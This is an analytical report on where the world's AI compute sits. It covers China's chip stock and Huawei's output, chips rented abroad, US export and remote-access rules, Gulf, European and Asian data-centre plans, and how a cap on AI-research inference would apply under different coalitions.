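The server maker Sugon's cluster in Zhengzhou, in central China, has 100,000 chips, nearly as many as Horinger. It would have 76,000 H100-equivalents of compute if the chips were as fast as the 910C, but only 15,000 if they were as fast as the H20. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the food-delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, whose total compute also depends on their speed. ServerNews reports that the government wants more clusters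 of 100,000 chips.

Horinger has about 3% of China's AI compute, so the rest must be spread over many sites. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 data centres of all kinds in China, run by over 60 operators. Capacity is more concentrated by user than by site. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity, nearly all of it rented.

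### Power and land are plentiful

China could house and power several times as many AI chips as it has. Everlyn and colleagues count over 24 GW of existing data-centre capacity, another 20 GW or so with scheduled opening dates, and 30 GW that companies have only announced. China's AI chips draw about 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent, so 3 million H100-equivalents draw about 4.5 GW, excluding servers and cooling. Chinese builders routinely finish a 100 MW data centre in under a year, and the country's grid companies plan to invest more than $746 billion between 2026 and 2030.

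Land isn't scarce either. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese towns and counties are competing for data centres and winning some from major cities, and that the worry there is overbuilding. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the gap with the United States.

Local grids can still cause delays. *China Mobile AI Cards* (Sean, 2026) reports that only 13.6% of the AI projects China Mobile planned for 2026 are running, because the company can install servers in 30 days but has to wait much longer for substations. Power is therefore sometimes a problem in China, but waiting for a substation delays a particular site by months, while the chip shortage affects every company and will last for years.

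In September 2026, Alibaba set a target of more than 20 GW of data centres worldwide by 2032, according to *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026). By November, its chief executive was warning that the company might scale back the plan until its own chips were ready, and that growth in its AI cloud business might slow from 53% to between 30% and 45% (Sean, *Alibaba Cloud*, 2026).

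### Why China can't make enough good chips

Three things limit Chinese production, and they make each other worse.

The first constraint is manufacturing. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best mass-production process. TSMC will fit about 224 million for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own before 2030. SMIC can print fine patterns with older machines by making several passes, but this is slower and produces more defects.

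High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is the tightest limit at present. It consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor so that data can move very fast between the memory and the processor. Before the US government restricted HBM in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled over 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. It used about 5,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI relies on forecasts that this will rise to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

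Huawei has adapted its chips to the HBM shortage. About half of the chips it will make in 2026 are 950PRs, which most likely use slower, more common memory instead of HBM. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, the part of inference in which a model reads its input. Prefill depends less on fast memory than writing the answer does. Huawei saves its HBM for another chip, the 950DT. AI systems doing research have to both read and write, so a stock made up largely of 950PRs would support fewer of them than one would estimate from its H100-equivalents.

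Chip quality is the remaining limit. Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. At 8-bit precision, the 950 equals about half an Nvidia H100, less than the 0.76 of Huawei's previous chip, the 910C. Huawei gave the 950 smaller processors, probably because SMIC's process makes too many defective large ones.

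A sixth building planned at Horinger, due in early 2028, would use Huawei's 950DT chips and add 37,000 H100-equivalents for 135 MW of power. That is about 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent, up from 2.1 kW in the buildings now running. Huawei can accept a less efficient chip because China can supply the electricity.

Software adds to the problem. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

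### How much Huawei will make

Epoch AI's median estimates are that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei's is just under 4% of Nvidia's. The figure is 6% at the extreme of Epoch's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei. By 2028 it could be about 1% if Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

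The 4% figure includes chips with foreign memory and chips with no HBM, which the 1% figure excludes, so the difference between them does not indicate a decline. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026, so on a consistent count it would rise relative to Nvidia's.

| Case | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all kinds of memory | 880,000 | under 4% |
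| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | about 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth of Chinese memory | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Epoch AI calls the fourth case implausible because Huawei would have to smuggle over $40 billion worth of memory. The last case assumes that China's memory industry grows far more than analysts expect.

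The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, according to a Hudson Institute piece by Feith. At 2.5 H100s per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch's figure. The two estimates probably differ because of different assumptions about how much foreign memory Huawei has left and whether the 950PR counts as an advanced chip.

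The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is right that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia by 2027, but it overstates the case. It argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by then would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. If Huawei now makes 4% as much as Nvidia, a hundredfold increase would put it at four times Nvidia's current output.

Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips, and Epoch AI assumes that companies other than Huawei will take 25% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 35% in 2028. If they use it about as well as Huawei does, China's total output with domestic HBM would be roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Adding between 1 and 1.5 million a year to China's stock of 3 million would increase it by 33–50% in the first year, while the world's stock more than doubles.

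### The case for faster growth

The government's plans are surprisingly modest by comparison. ServerNews reports that the government aims to quadruple AI compute by 2030. From July 2026, that requires about 37% growth a year, which is close to what domestic production could supply and far below the 177% that the government reported for the year to June. Officials may have set a target they were sure to meet, or they may expect the chip shortage to last.

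Huawei's own plans are more ambitious. In September 2026 it presented an accelerated chip roadmap (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). It also plans to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links up to 8,192 chips with a fast network, and the one planned for late 2027 links 15,488, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. These counts overstate Huawei's advantage, because every chip in Nvidia's rack can reach every other at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's system have to share connections. Still, some models divide well among many chips, and for them the larger system could partly make up for the weaker chips.

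Inference is also where Huawei does best. Its 950DT has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and may cost about $20,000, while Nvidia's B300 has 8 and costs about $40,000, so the two offer about the same bandwidth per dollar. Measured by total memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. The 1% forecast may therefore understate Huawei's output for running AI researchers by a factor of about three, though even 3% is small.

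A more political argument is that the controls speed China up, because Chinese companies that can't buy American chips have to buy Chinese ones, and their money and engineering effort improve the product. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) attributes this view to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among others. It has some merit for software, since Chinese AI companies that have to use Ascend chips find the faults and help to fix them. The argument is less convincing for HBM and lithography, because Huawei already has more demand than it can meet and extra customers won't help it print smaller transistors.

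Rhodium Group estimates the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. With strict controls, the ratio in 2030 would be 17 if Chinese production grows slowly and 5 if it grows quickly. With looser controls that let Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, the ratio would fall from a peak of 7 in 2027 to 5 with slow growth or 3 with fast growth.

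Rhodium's fast case, in which the US has 5 times as much AI compute as China under strict controls, is hard to reconcile with Epoch's forecasts. Suppose Nvidia makes 100 million H100-equivalents a year from 2028 to 2030, about its expected 2028 output, and three-quarters of them go to the United States. The US stock would grow by 225 million, and China would need to add about 45 million to keep the ratio at 5. In Epoch's optimistic case, Huawei makes at most 18 million in 2030 and far fewer in each of the two years before. Rhodium's fast case would therefore require either much higher Chinese production or much slower US growth. This is possible, but a ratio above 10 seems more likely if the controls hold.

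### What the United States allows

The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations, remain off limits. The rules for weaker chips have changed several times. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but by then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying it.

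The H200 is the most powerful Nvidia chip that China can get under licence. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists one condition, that the exporter must show the sale won't reduce the chip-making capacity available to US customers. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a case in which China receives three million H200s in 2026. Each counts as one H100-equivalent, so this would have more than doubled China's stock at the end of 2025.

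Almost no chips are moving through this channel for now. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh 2026) reports that Nvidia announced a halt to all sales to China on 17 November and that Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia's chips anyway. But the licensing policy still exists, and either government could change its mind. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between strict and loose controls.

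The newest rule, which the Commerce Department released as an interim final rule on 15 November 2026, covers remote access to chips outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from evading export controls by renting chips. Until that date, a Chinese company that could not legally import a Blackwell chip could generally rent one in Malaysia.

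The rule took effect on 19 November. It restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres that serve customers from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also adds licence requirements for five countries, which Parekh lists as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. Data centres there that already host advanced chips for Chinese users have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the change as significantly more scrutiny of data centres abroad. The rule also affects China's domestic chip supply, because it makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

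### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

The most direct estimate of rented compute is about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports this estimate, citing the *South China Morning Post*. The article dates from October, so its 2027 forecast doesn't account for the new rule.

Data-centre leases offer a check on the estimate of 1 million. Everlyn and colleagues expect the large Chinese internet companies to double their overseas leases between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW, which implies about 2 GW today. Outside China, an H100-equivalent needs a little over 0.6 kW for the chip and perhaps 1 kW with its server and cooling. The leased space would therefore hold about 2 million H100-equivalents if AI chips filled all of it, but the same companies also use their foreign data centres to run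 shopping sites, video apps and ordinary cloud services. However, the 2 GW excludes hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies rent directly from Western clouds. A total of 1 million is therefore plausible, though anything from half a million to 2 million would fit the evidence.

A single supplier can account for a large part of this. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers, had about 86,000 Nvidia chips in its data centres, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.2 H100s, so the total is about 190,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice Horinger's capacity. No public evidence establishes that Chinese customers used all of the chips. The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms on its trade blacklist on 23 November.

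Rented chips also tend to be better than those in China. Parekh, citing *The Information*, writes that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI got the vast majority of its Nvidia compute from data centres abroad. Since the rule came out, Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

The roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in China and 1 million rented abroad give Chinese companies about 4 million. Rhodium Group's ratio of about 6 between US and Chinese compute would give them about 6 million, if the United States has around 37 million at the end of 2026. The lower figure relies on Epoch's careful count of chips through 2025, and the higher one may include undocumented smuggling and rentals, so 4 to 6 million is a fair range.

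The amount of compute that Chinese companies still rent after the winter depends on enforcement. They can rent through front companies in countries not named in the rule, and the Commerce Department would have to find out who is behind each lease. If most data centres in the five countries apply for licences and the department refuses them, the rented total could fall well below 1 million by spring 2027.

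## AI compute in the Gulf states, Europe and the rest of Asia

Epoch AI estimates from customs data that about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, and about 10% is in China. If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 18% comes to 9 million. Europe probably has 2 to 2.5 million of these, and dozens of other countries share the rest.

Researchers can name the sites of only a small part of the AI compute outside the United States, China and the European Union. The cluster data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) include about 200,000 H100-equivalents there in July 2025, while the customs-based share implies roughly 1.6 million. The cluster data therefore covered about an eighth of the total. They covered only 10–20% of AI compute worldwide, so the gap is not evidence of secret data centres.

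American companies own much of this compute. The five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute, and 72% of the world's total is in the United States. If the hyperscalers kept all their chips there, all other owners in the country would have only 1% of the total, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone has about 2%. If the other owners hold 8% of world compute in the United States, the hyperscalers have 7% abroad, which is more than a third of the 18%. The 71% and 72% figures come from different datasets, so this estimate is rough.

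### The United Arab Emirates

The best-known project is a campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5 GW site with a first phase of 1 GW. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that two buildings with a combined 200 MW were complete, which is 4% of the planned campus. Another 800 MW belongs to Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster whose construction began in 2025. The remaining 4 GW is still only planned.

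At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little over 200 MW, according to *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the two Abu Dhabi buildings, with 200 MW between them, could hold around 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the world's AI compute. They may hold far fewer today, because operators take about a year to fill a site of this size.

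The campus has an Emirati owner but depends on American suppliers. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, leads the project. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank are partners. Oracle's chairman has said the finished 1 GW cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced AI models. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the Emirates got access to Nvidia's chips by agreeing to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres.

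Electricity may limit the later phases. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). The Emirates also have smaller AI sites. Amazon runs data centres there, and the developer of the Abu Dhabi buildings is about to deliver a 100 MW site in Ajman.

### What the war with Iran changed

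The war began in February 2026. Iran answered American and Israeli air strikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked.

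Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Emirates were revising the 5 GW plan. The later phases would probably become a network of data centres across the country, some underground, instead of one campus of 26 square kilometres. Officials were considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign includes missile and drone interceptors, and probably blast-resistant concrete and spare power and cooling systems. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

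Spreading the chips out would hurt training more than inference. A large training run needs fast connections between all its chips, while each copy of an AI researcher needs only one machine or a few, which can be in any building. The same 5 GW could therefore support about as many AI researchers in ten places as in one. But foreign analysts would find the chips harder to count. Researchers estimated the size of Huawei's Horinger site from the cooling units on its roofs, a method that wouldn't work for a data centre inside a mountain.

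The war has so far caused little visible delay to the first phase. The two buildings were complete 19 months after the project's launch ceremony. Before the war, Carnegie estimated that a typical Emirati project would take 22 months from approval to first operation.

The effect on investment is harder to judge. In April Epoch AI thought a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the global build-out but could disrupt the flow of Gulf money into AI. In July a consortium that includes BlackRock and Abu Dhabi's MGX completed its purchase of Aligned, an American data-centre company, at an enterprise value of $40 billion. The group then committed another $5 billion (Rahman, 2026, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*). Buyers usually agree on a purchase like this months before they complete it, so the $5 billion is better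 evidence than the purchase that Gulf investors kept spending during the war. However, that money adds to compute in the United States, not in the Gulf.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia has large plans but little documented compute. Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 GW. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reports in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* that Humain says work is on schedule despite the war. Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 83 MW, just over 1% of the planned capacity, while the full 6 GW would cost about $180 billion. Humain will presumably raise more, but its plan is still far from being funded and built.

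*Compute Forecast*, from Europe 2031, a scenario project on Europe's place in AI, has a separate list of gigawatt-scale announcements. The list has three Saudi projects, totalling 3.5 GW, and none in Qatar. Qatar has the money and natural gas to build large data centres, but its AI compute is probably small for now.

### How announced projects inflate the Gulf's rank

TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks the Emirates second in the world, with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, and China seventh, with 400,000. Counting one planned campus greatly distorts this ranking. The Emirati figure is nearly the same as in the Voronoi chart, and both exceed the whole world's stock at the end of 2025.

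TRG took its data from the old cluster list, which included planned sites, and lists the Emirates at 6.4 GW of power capacity. The two finished buildings have 3% of that capacity and could hold 250,000 H100-equivalents. Counting only those buildings moves the Emirates from second place to seventh, even with every other country's planned sites still in the ranking. South Korea is fourth with 5.1 million H100-equivalents, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating there in June 2026.

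More careful work can have the same problem. In the Federal Reserve's data, countries outside the United States, the EU and China have 12% of existing capacity (leaving China out of the total) but 43% of the capacity planned by 2030. About two-thirds of their planned total comes from a single increase in the last year. At one petaflop per H100, that increase is about 22 million H100-equivalents, so it must be mostly the Abu Dhabi campus. Without it, their planned share would be 20%.

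Europe 2031's forecast is more plausible. It puts about 11% of world AI compute outside the United States, China and Europe by the end of the decade. That share would be about 41 GW of the roughly 370 GW it forecasts for the world in 2031. The gigawatt-scale announcements it lists for six of these countries total almost 24 GW, so even this forecast would require many projects that are not on the list.

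### Europe

Most estimates give Europe about 5% of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031 and *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) both use that figure, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the EU alone below 5%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent counts would be, because such estimates tend to draw on the same few datasets.

The share may already be lower. Europe 2031's database of AI data centres of at least 10 MW suggests that Europe will have about 2 GW at the end of 2026. The world had around 30 GW at the start of the year, and Europe 2031 estimates that this total is growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would bring it to about 66 GW by the end. Europe's share would then be about 3%. The database might miss AI chips in ordinary cloud data centres, though Europe 2031 expects these to be few.

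Most of Europe's AI compute running today is in the Nordic countries. In June 2026, all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe seemed to have less computing power combined than the single site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

*Europe 2031* forecasts almost 21 GW of capacity by 2031, nine-tenths of which isn't running yet. France would have 37% of it, or almost 8 GW, and Norway and Germany about 1.9 GW each. The biggest sites would be gigawatt-scale projects in France and Portugal. The Netherlands, Romania, Norway, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom would each have at least one site above 500 MW. The forecast optimistically assumes that companies and governments will complete most of what they have announced. The European Commission's "AI Gigafactories" programme drew 76 expressions of interest in 2025, but a year later nobody had started building one.

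Even so, Europe's plans have grown quickly. In the Federal Reserve's data, which end in mid-2025, the EU has only about 2.6 million H100-equivalents by 2030, nearly all added in one step in 2028. Twenty-one gigawatts would power at least eight times as many. Some of the difference comes from countries outside the EU and some from sites the older data missed, but much of it must come from new announcements.

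Public data don't show how much of Europe's compute belongs to European companies. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows why location and ownership need to be counted separately. It divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones a country's companies supply and which ones operate on its territory. Swiss companies have nine positions in the chain, but only one is in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position held by its companies and four on its territory. Neither ownership nor location proves that a government controls the activity.

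European governments could try to attract more chips, and Europe 2031 describes a scenario in which Europe reaches 15% of world compute by 2031. About nine percentage points of that would come from the US share and 1.5 from China's. Chipmakers are already producing close to their maximum, so more chips for Europe would mean fewer for other regions.

### Japan, South Korea and India

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that Japan has only a marginal share of AI compute, but companies have announced data centres of several hundred megawatts there. Japan currently matters more as an investor than as a location for data centres, since SoftBank is a partner in Stargate in both the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

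South Korea has announced two very large projects, of 3 GW and 1 GW, but the country has struggled to expand its grid. More than half of its power-line upgrades have run late in recent years, and one major line to the capital region is eight years behind schedule. South Korea has no major publicly known cluster, but companies there surely use many AI chips in ordinary data centres, and the customs-based method would count those chips.

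India has announced three projects totalling 5 GW. TRG's ranking lists India with 493,000 AI chips and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, but neither figure is a safe estimate of what runs today because the ranking includes planned sites as well as existing ones. Construction and labour costs in India are low, and the main difficulty is that building is slow. The American company Colt began operating a 100 MW data centre in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

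### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia and Singapore matter more for a cap than their size suggests, because Chinese companies rent chips in the region. If Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, and between a fifth and a half of these are in Malaysia, they rent 200,000 to 500,000 there. That is one to two times what the finished Abu Dhabi buildings could hold. Malaysia's share is a guess, and the new American licensing rule may reduce the total this winter.

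Customs records are a poor measure of Malaysia's stock because some chips only pass through the country. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records. If a chip equivalent to 2.5 H100s costs $40,000, that gap represents at most 200,000 H100-equivalents, and fewer if some of the money paid for the rest of the server. This is only about 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but it could be a large error for Malaysia.

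Singapore matters both as a location for chips and as a base for companies such as Megaspeed. Country totals can mislead here because chips in Malaysia may serve Chinese users, and a company in Singapore may operate chips in another country.

### Canada, Australia and Brazil

Canada has announced two projects with a combined 3.6 GW. Its cheap power and cool climate suit data centres, and it is close to American customers and suppliers. Brazil has announced two projects totalling 2.5 GW. Australia has plans for several sites of hundreds of megawatts each and at least one on the gigawatt scale, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major AI cluster operating there. They expect the gigawatt-scale Australian and French projects to match, at best, what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

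The World Bank calculates that middle-income countries other than China and India, a group that includes Brazil and Malaysia, have 48% of the world's people but only 1% of the capacity of the top 500 supercomputers. Commercial AI data centres rarely enter supercomputer rankings, so this figure is probably too low for Malaysia. It is a fairer guide to Brazil, where the 2.5 GW would probably start from almost nothing.

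### Why companies build where they do

Governments often compete for data centres with cheap electricity and tax breaks. In the Carnegie study, Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that governments should compete on speed. They modelled the lifetime value of the same hypothetical 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries by estimating the owner's spending on chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes over twelve years, the revenue from selling computing time, and the value of the business at the end. They valued the American data centre at about $10 billion, then changed one assumption at a time.

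| Change to a 100 MW data centre in the United States | Lost value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

A year's delay costs about 23% more than a doubling of electricity prices, because a full data centre of this size earns nearly $200 million a month, while electricity costs less than 5% of its revenue in the model. The data centre also closes a year later, so the delay postpones revenue rather than eliminating a whole year of it, but money that arrives later is worth less. Differences in land and labour costs matter little because chips and other computing equipment account for 70–80% of the initial cost, and their price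 is similar everywhere.

The first six months of delay cost $353 million, the next six only $190 million and the six after that $334 million. No economic reason explains the lower cost of the second six months, so it may be an artefact of how the model assigns income to tax years. A straight line between the six-month and eighteen-month results would put the cost of a year's delay at $615 million, which makes the case for speed a little stronger.

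The model assumes customers pay $10 an hour for each GB200 and use 70% of the available time. A 5% rise in revenue increases the data centre's value by 8.5%, more than any country gains from its location. If the price of computing time fell sharply, a delay would cost less and cheap power would matter more.

The Emirates rank first, 3.5% ahead of the United States. Finland, Canada and India follow, and Germany is last, mainly because projects there wait so long for power. The margins are small enough that a change in how fast a country builds could reorder the list. The United States would rank first if it built nine months faster and fifth if it built a year slower. India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster.

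The baseline leaves out the war, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues added a short-war scenario, with six months of delay, 10% higher costs for everything except computing equipment, and annual insurance at 0.5% of the initial investment. In that scenario, the Emirates fall to 1.7% below the United States. In a prolonged war, with a year's delay, 20% higher costs and 1% insurance, they fall to sixth place, 7.8% below the United States.

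Even the prolonged-war scenario may underestimate the cost of insurance. By one estimate, $100 million of war cover cost $5 million, or 5%, after the fighting started. If that was a yearly premium and it lasted, it would be five times what the scenario assumes. Construction, however, looks closer to the short-war scenario, or better, judging by the completed buildings in Abu Dhabi.

The model explains why developers wanted to build in the Emirates, but not why the country still has so little compute. A 3.5% advantage can't be the main influence on location if the top-ranked country has perhaps 1% of the world's AI compute and the second-ranked has 72%. The model leaves out permission to buy chips, which the Emirates had to negotiate with Washington. American companies also had sites, staff and customers at home before the boom began. Speed probably affects how a company chooses among places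 where it can already get chips, so it matters more for Germany or India than for a country under export controls.

The table below gives the best available figures for each country. The planned figures are for power capacity and include projects that may never open.

| Country or region | Current capacity | Planned capacity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 200 MW of finished buildings on the main campus (room for about 250,000 H100-equivalents), plus smaller sites | 5 GW, of which 1 GW is finished or under construction | High for the finished buildings, low beyond the first 1 GW |
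| Saudi Arabia | No reliable total | 3.5 GW to more than 6 GW | Low |
| Qatar | Probably small | No known gigawatt-scale project | Low |
| Europe | About 2 GW (2–2.5 million H100-equivalents) | Almost 21 GW by 2031, including almost 8 GW in France and about 1.9 GW each in Norway and Germany | Medium for current capacity, low for plans |
| Japan | Small share of the world total | Sites of several hundred megawatts | Low |
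| South Korea | No major publicly known cluster | 4 GW | Medium for current clusters, low for plans |
| Malaysia | Perhaps 200,000–500,000 H100-equivalents in Chinese use, plus others | Sites of several hundred megawatts | Low |
| Singapore | No reliable total | No known gigawatt-scale project | Low |
| India | No reliable total | 5 GW | Low |
| Canada | No reliable total | 3.6 GW | Low |
| Australia | No major publicly known cluster | At least one gigawatt-scale project and several smaller ones | Medium for current clusters, low for plans |
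| Brazil | Probably very small | 2.5 GW | Low |

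## What remains outside under different coalitions

If only the United States capped inference for AI research, about 28% of the world's AI compute would be outside the cap. If Europe and America's Asian allies joined, roughly 17% would be outside. Adding the Gulf states and Southeast Asia would reduce that to about 12%, most of it in China. A cap adopted only by the United States and China would leave at most 18% outside. These figures count compute by where the chips are. Less would be outside if the cap also applied to companies' operations abroad or to the chips themselves, wherever they were.

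### Territory, nationality and chip licences

A territorial cap covers every data centre inside the member countries, whoever owns it. It is the easiest kind of cap to enforce, but it does not cover data centres anywhere else.

A cap by nationality covers a country's companies wherever they operate. It can apply to the companies that own the chips, which would make Microsoft responsible for what its cloud customers do with them, or to the companies that use the chips, which would include OpenAI wherever it rents. The owner and user are often different companies, since most frontier developers don't own the chips they run on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*.

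A government can also attach conditions to chip licences. US export law covers many AI chips made abroad with American technology, including those made for Nvidia in Taiwan. Where an export needs a licence, the Commerce Department could grant it on condition that the buyer admits inspectors, reports how it uses the chips, or keeps AI research below a limit. No US rule sets such a limit yet.

The table applies these rules to three awkward cases, assuming that only the United States has adopted the cap.

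| Case | Territory | Nationality of owner | Nationality of user | Chip licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-owned data centre in Malaysia, rented by a Chinese company | Outside | Inside | Outside | Inside, above about 750 H100s |
| Emirati-owned site, leased to a US developer | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| European government's own cluster | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside under current law |

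In the Malaysian case, a cap on owners would work only if the American owner could find out what its Chinese customer was doing, which cloud contracts don't normally allow. The owner might prefer to end the contract.

The Emirati case resembles Stargate UAE. If OpenAI, one of the project's partners, ran AI researchers there, a cap on American users would apply to that work. If an Emirati developer then took over the lease, the building would again be outside the cap, unless the terms of the chip licence kept it inside.

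The European cluster is the hardest to bring under the cap. A single foreign government owns, uses and hosts it, and the United States doesn't currently require a licence to send AI chips to most of Europe, so the cluster comes under the cap only if that government joins.

### What US law already does about rented chips

Until November 2026, US export controls mostly did not apply to renting computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

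The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that gap but doesn't close it. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore also counts.

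"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Chinese companies could try to stay below it by renting a little in many places, but data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To rent a million H100-equivalents without a licence, they would need more than 1,300 data centres that don't share work with each other.

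The rule also applies to some chips that are already abroad. The owner or operator of a data centre needs a licence once the data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, even if it bought its chips years earlier. Data centres that already had such customers and miss the February deadline "face future export restrictions". That is a serious penalty, because an operator that can't buy new chips will soon have only outdated ones to rent out.

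*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries exempts American companies that file monthly reports. The exemption applies only to that requirement, so an American-owned data centre in Malaysia still needs a licence to serve large Chinese customers. Current law therefore reaches the first case in the table. However, it regulates who may use the chips, and a company that gets a licence can do as much AI research on them as it likes.

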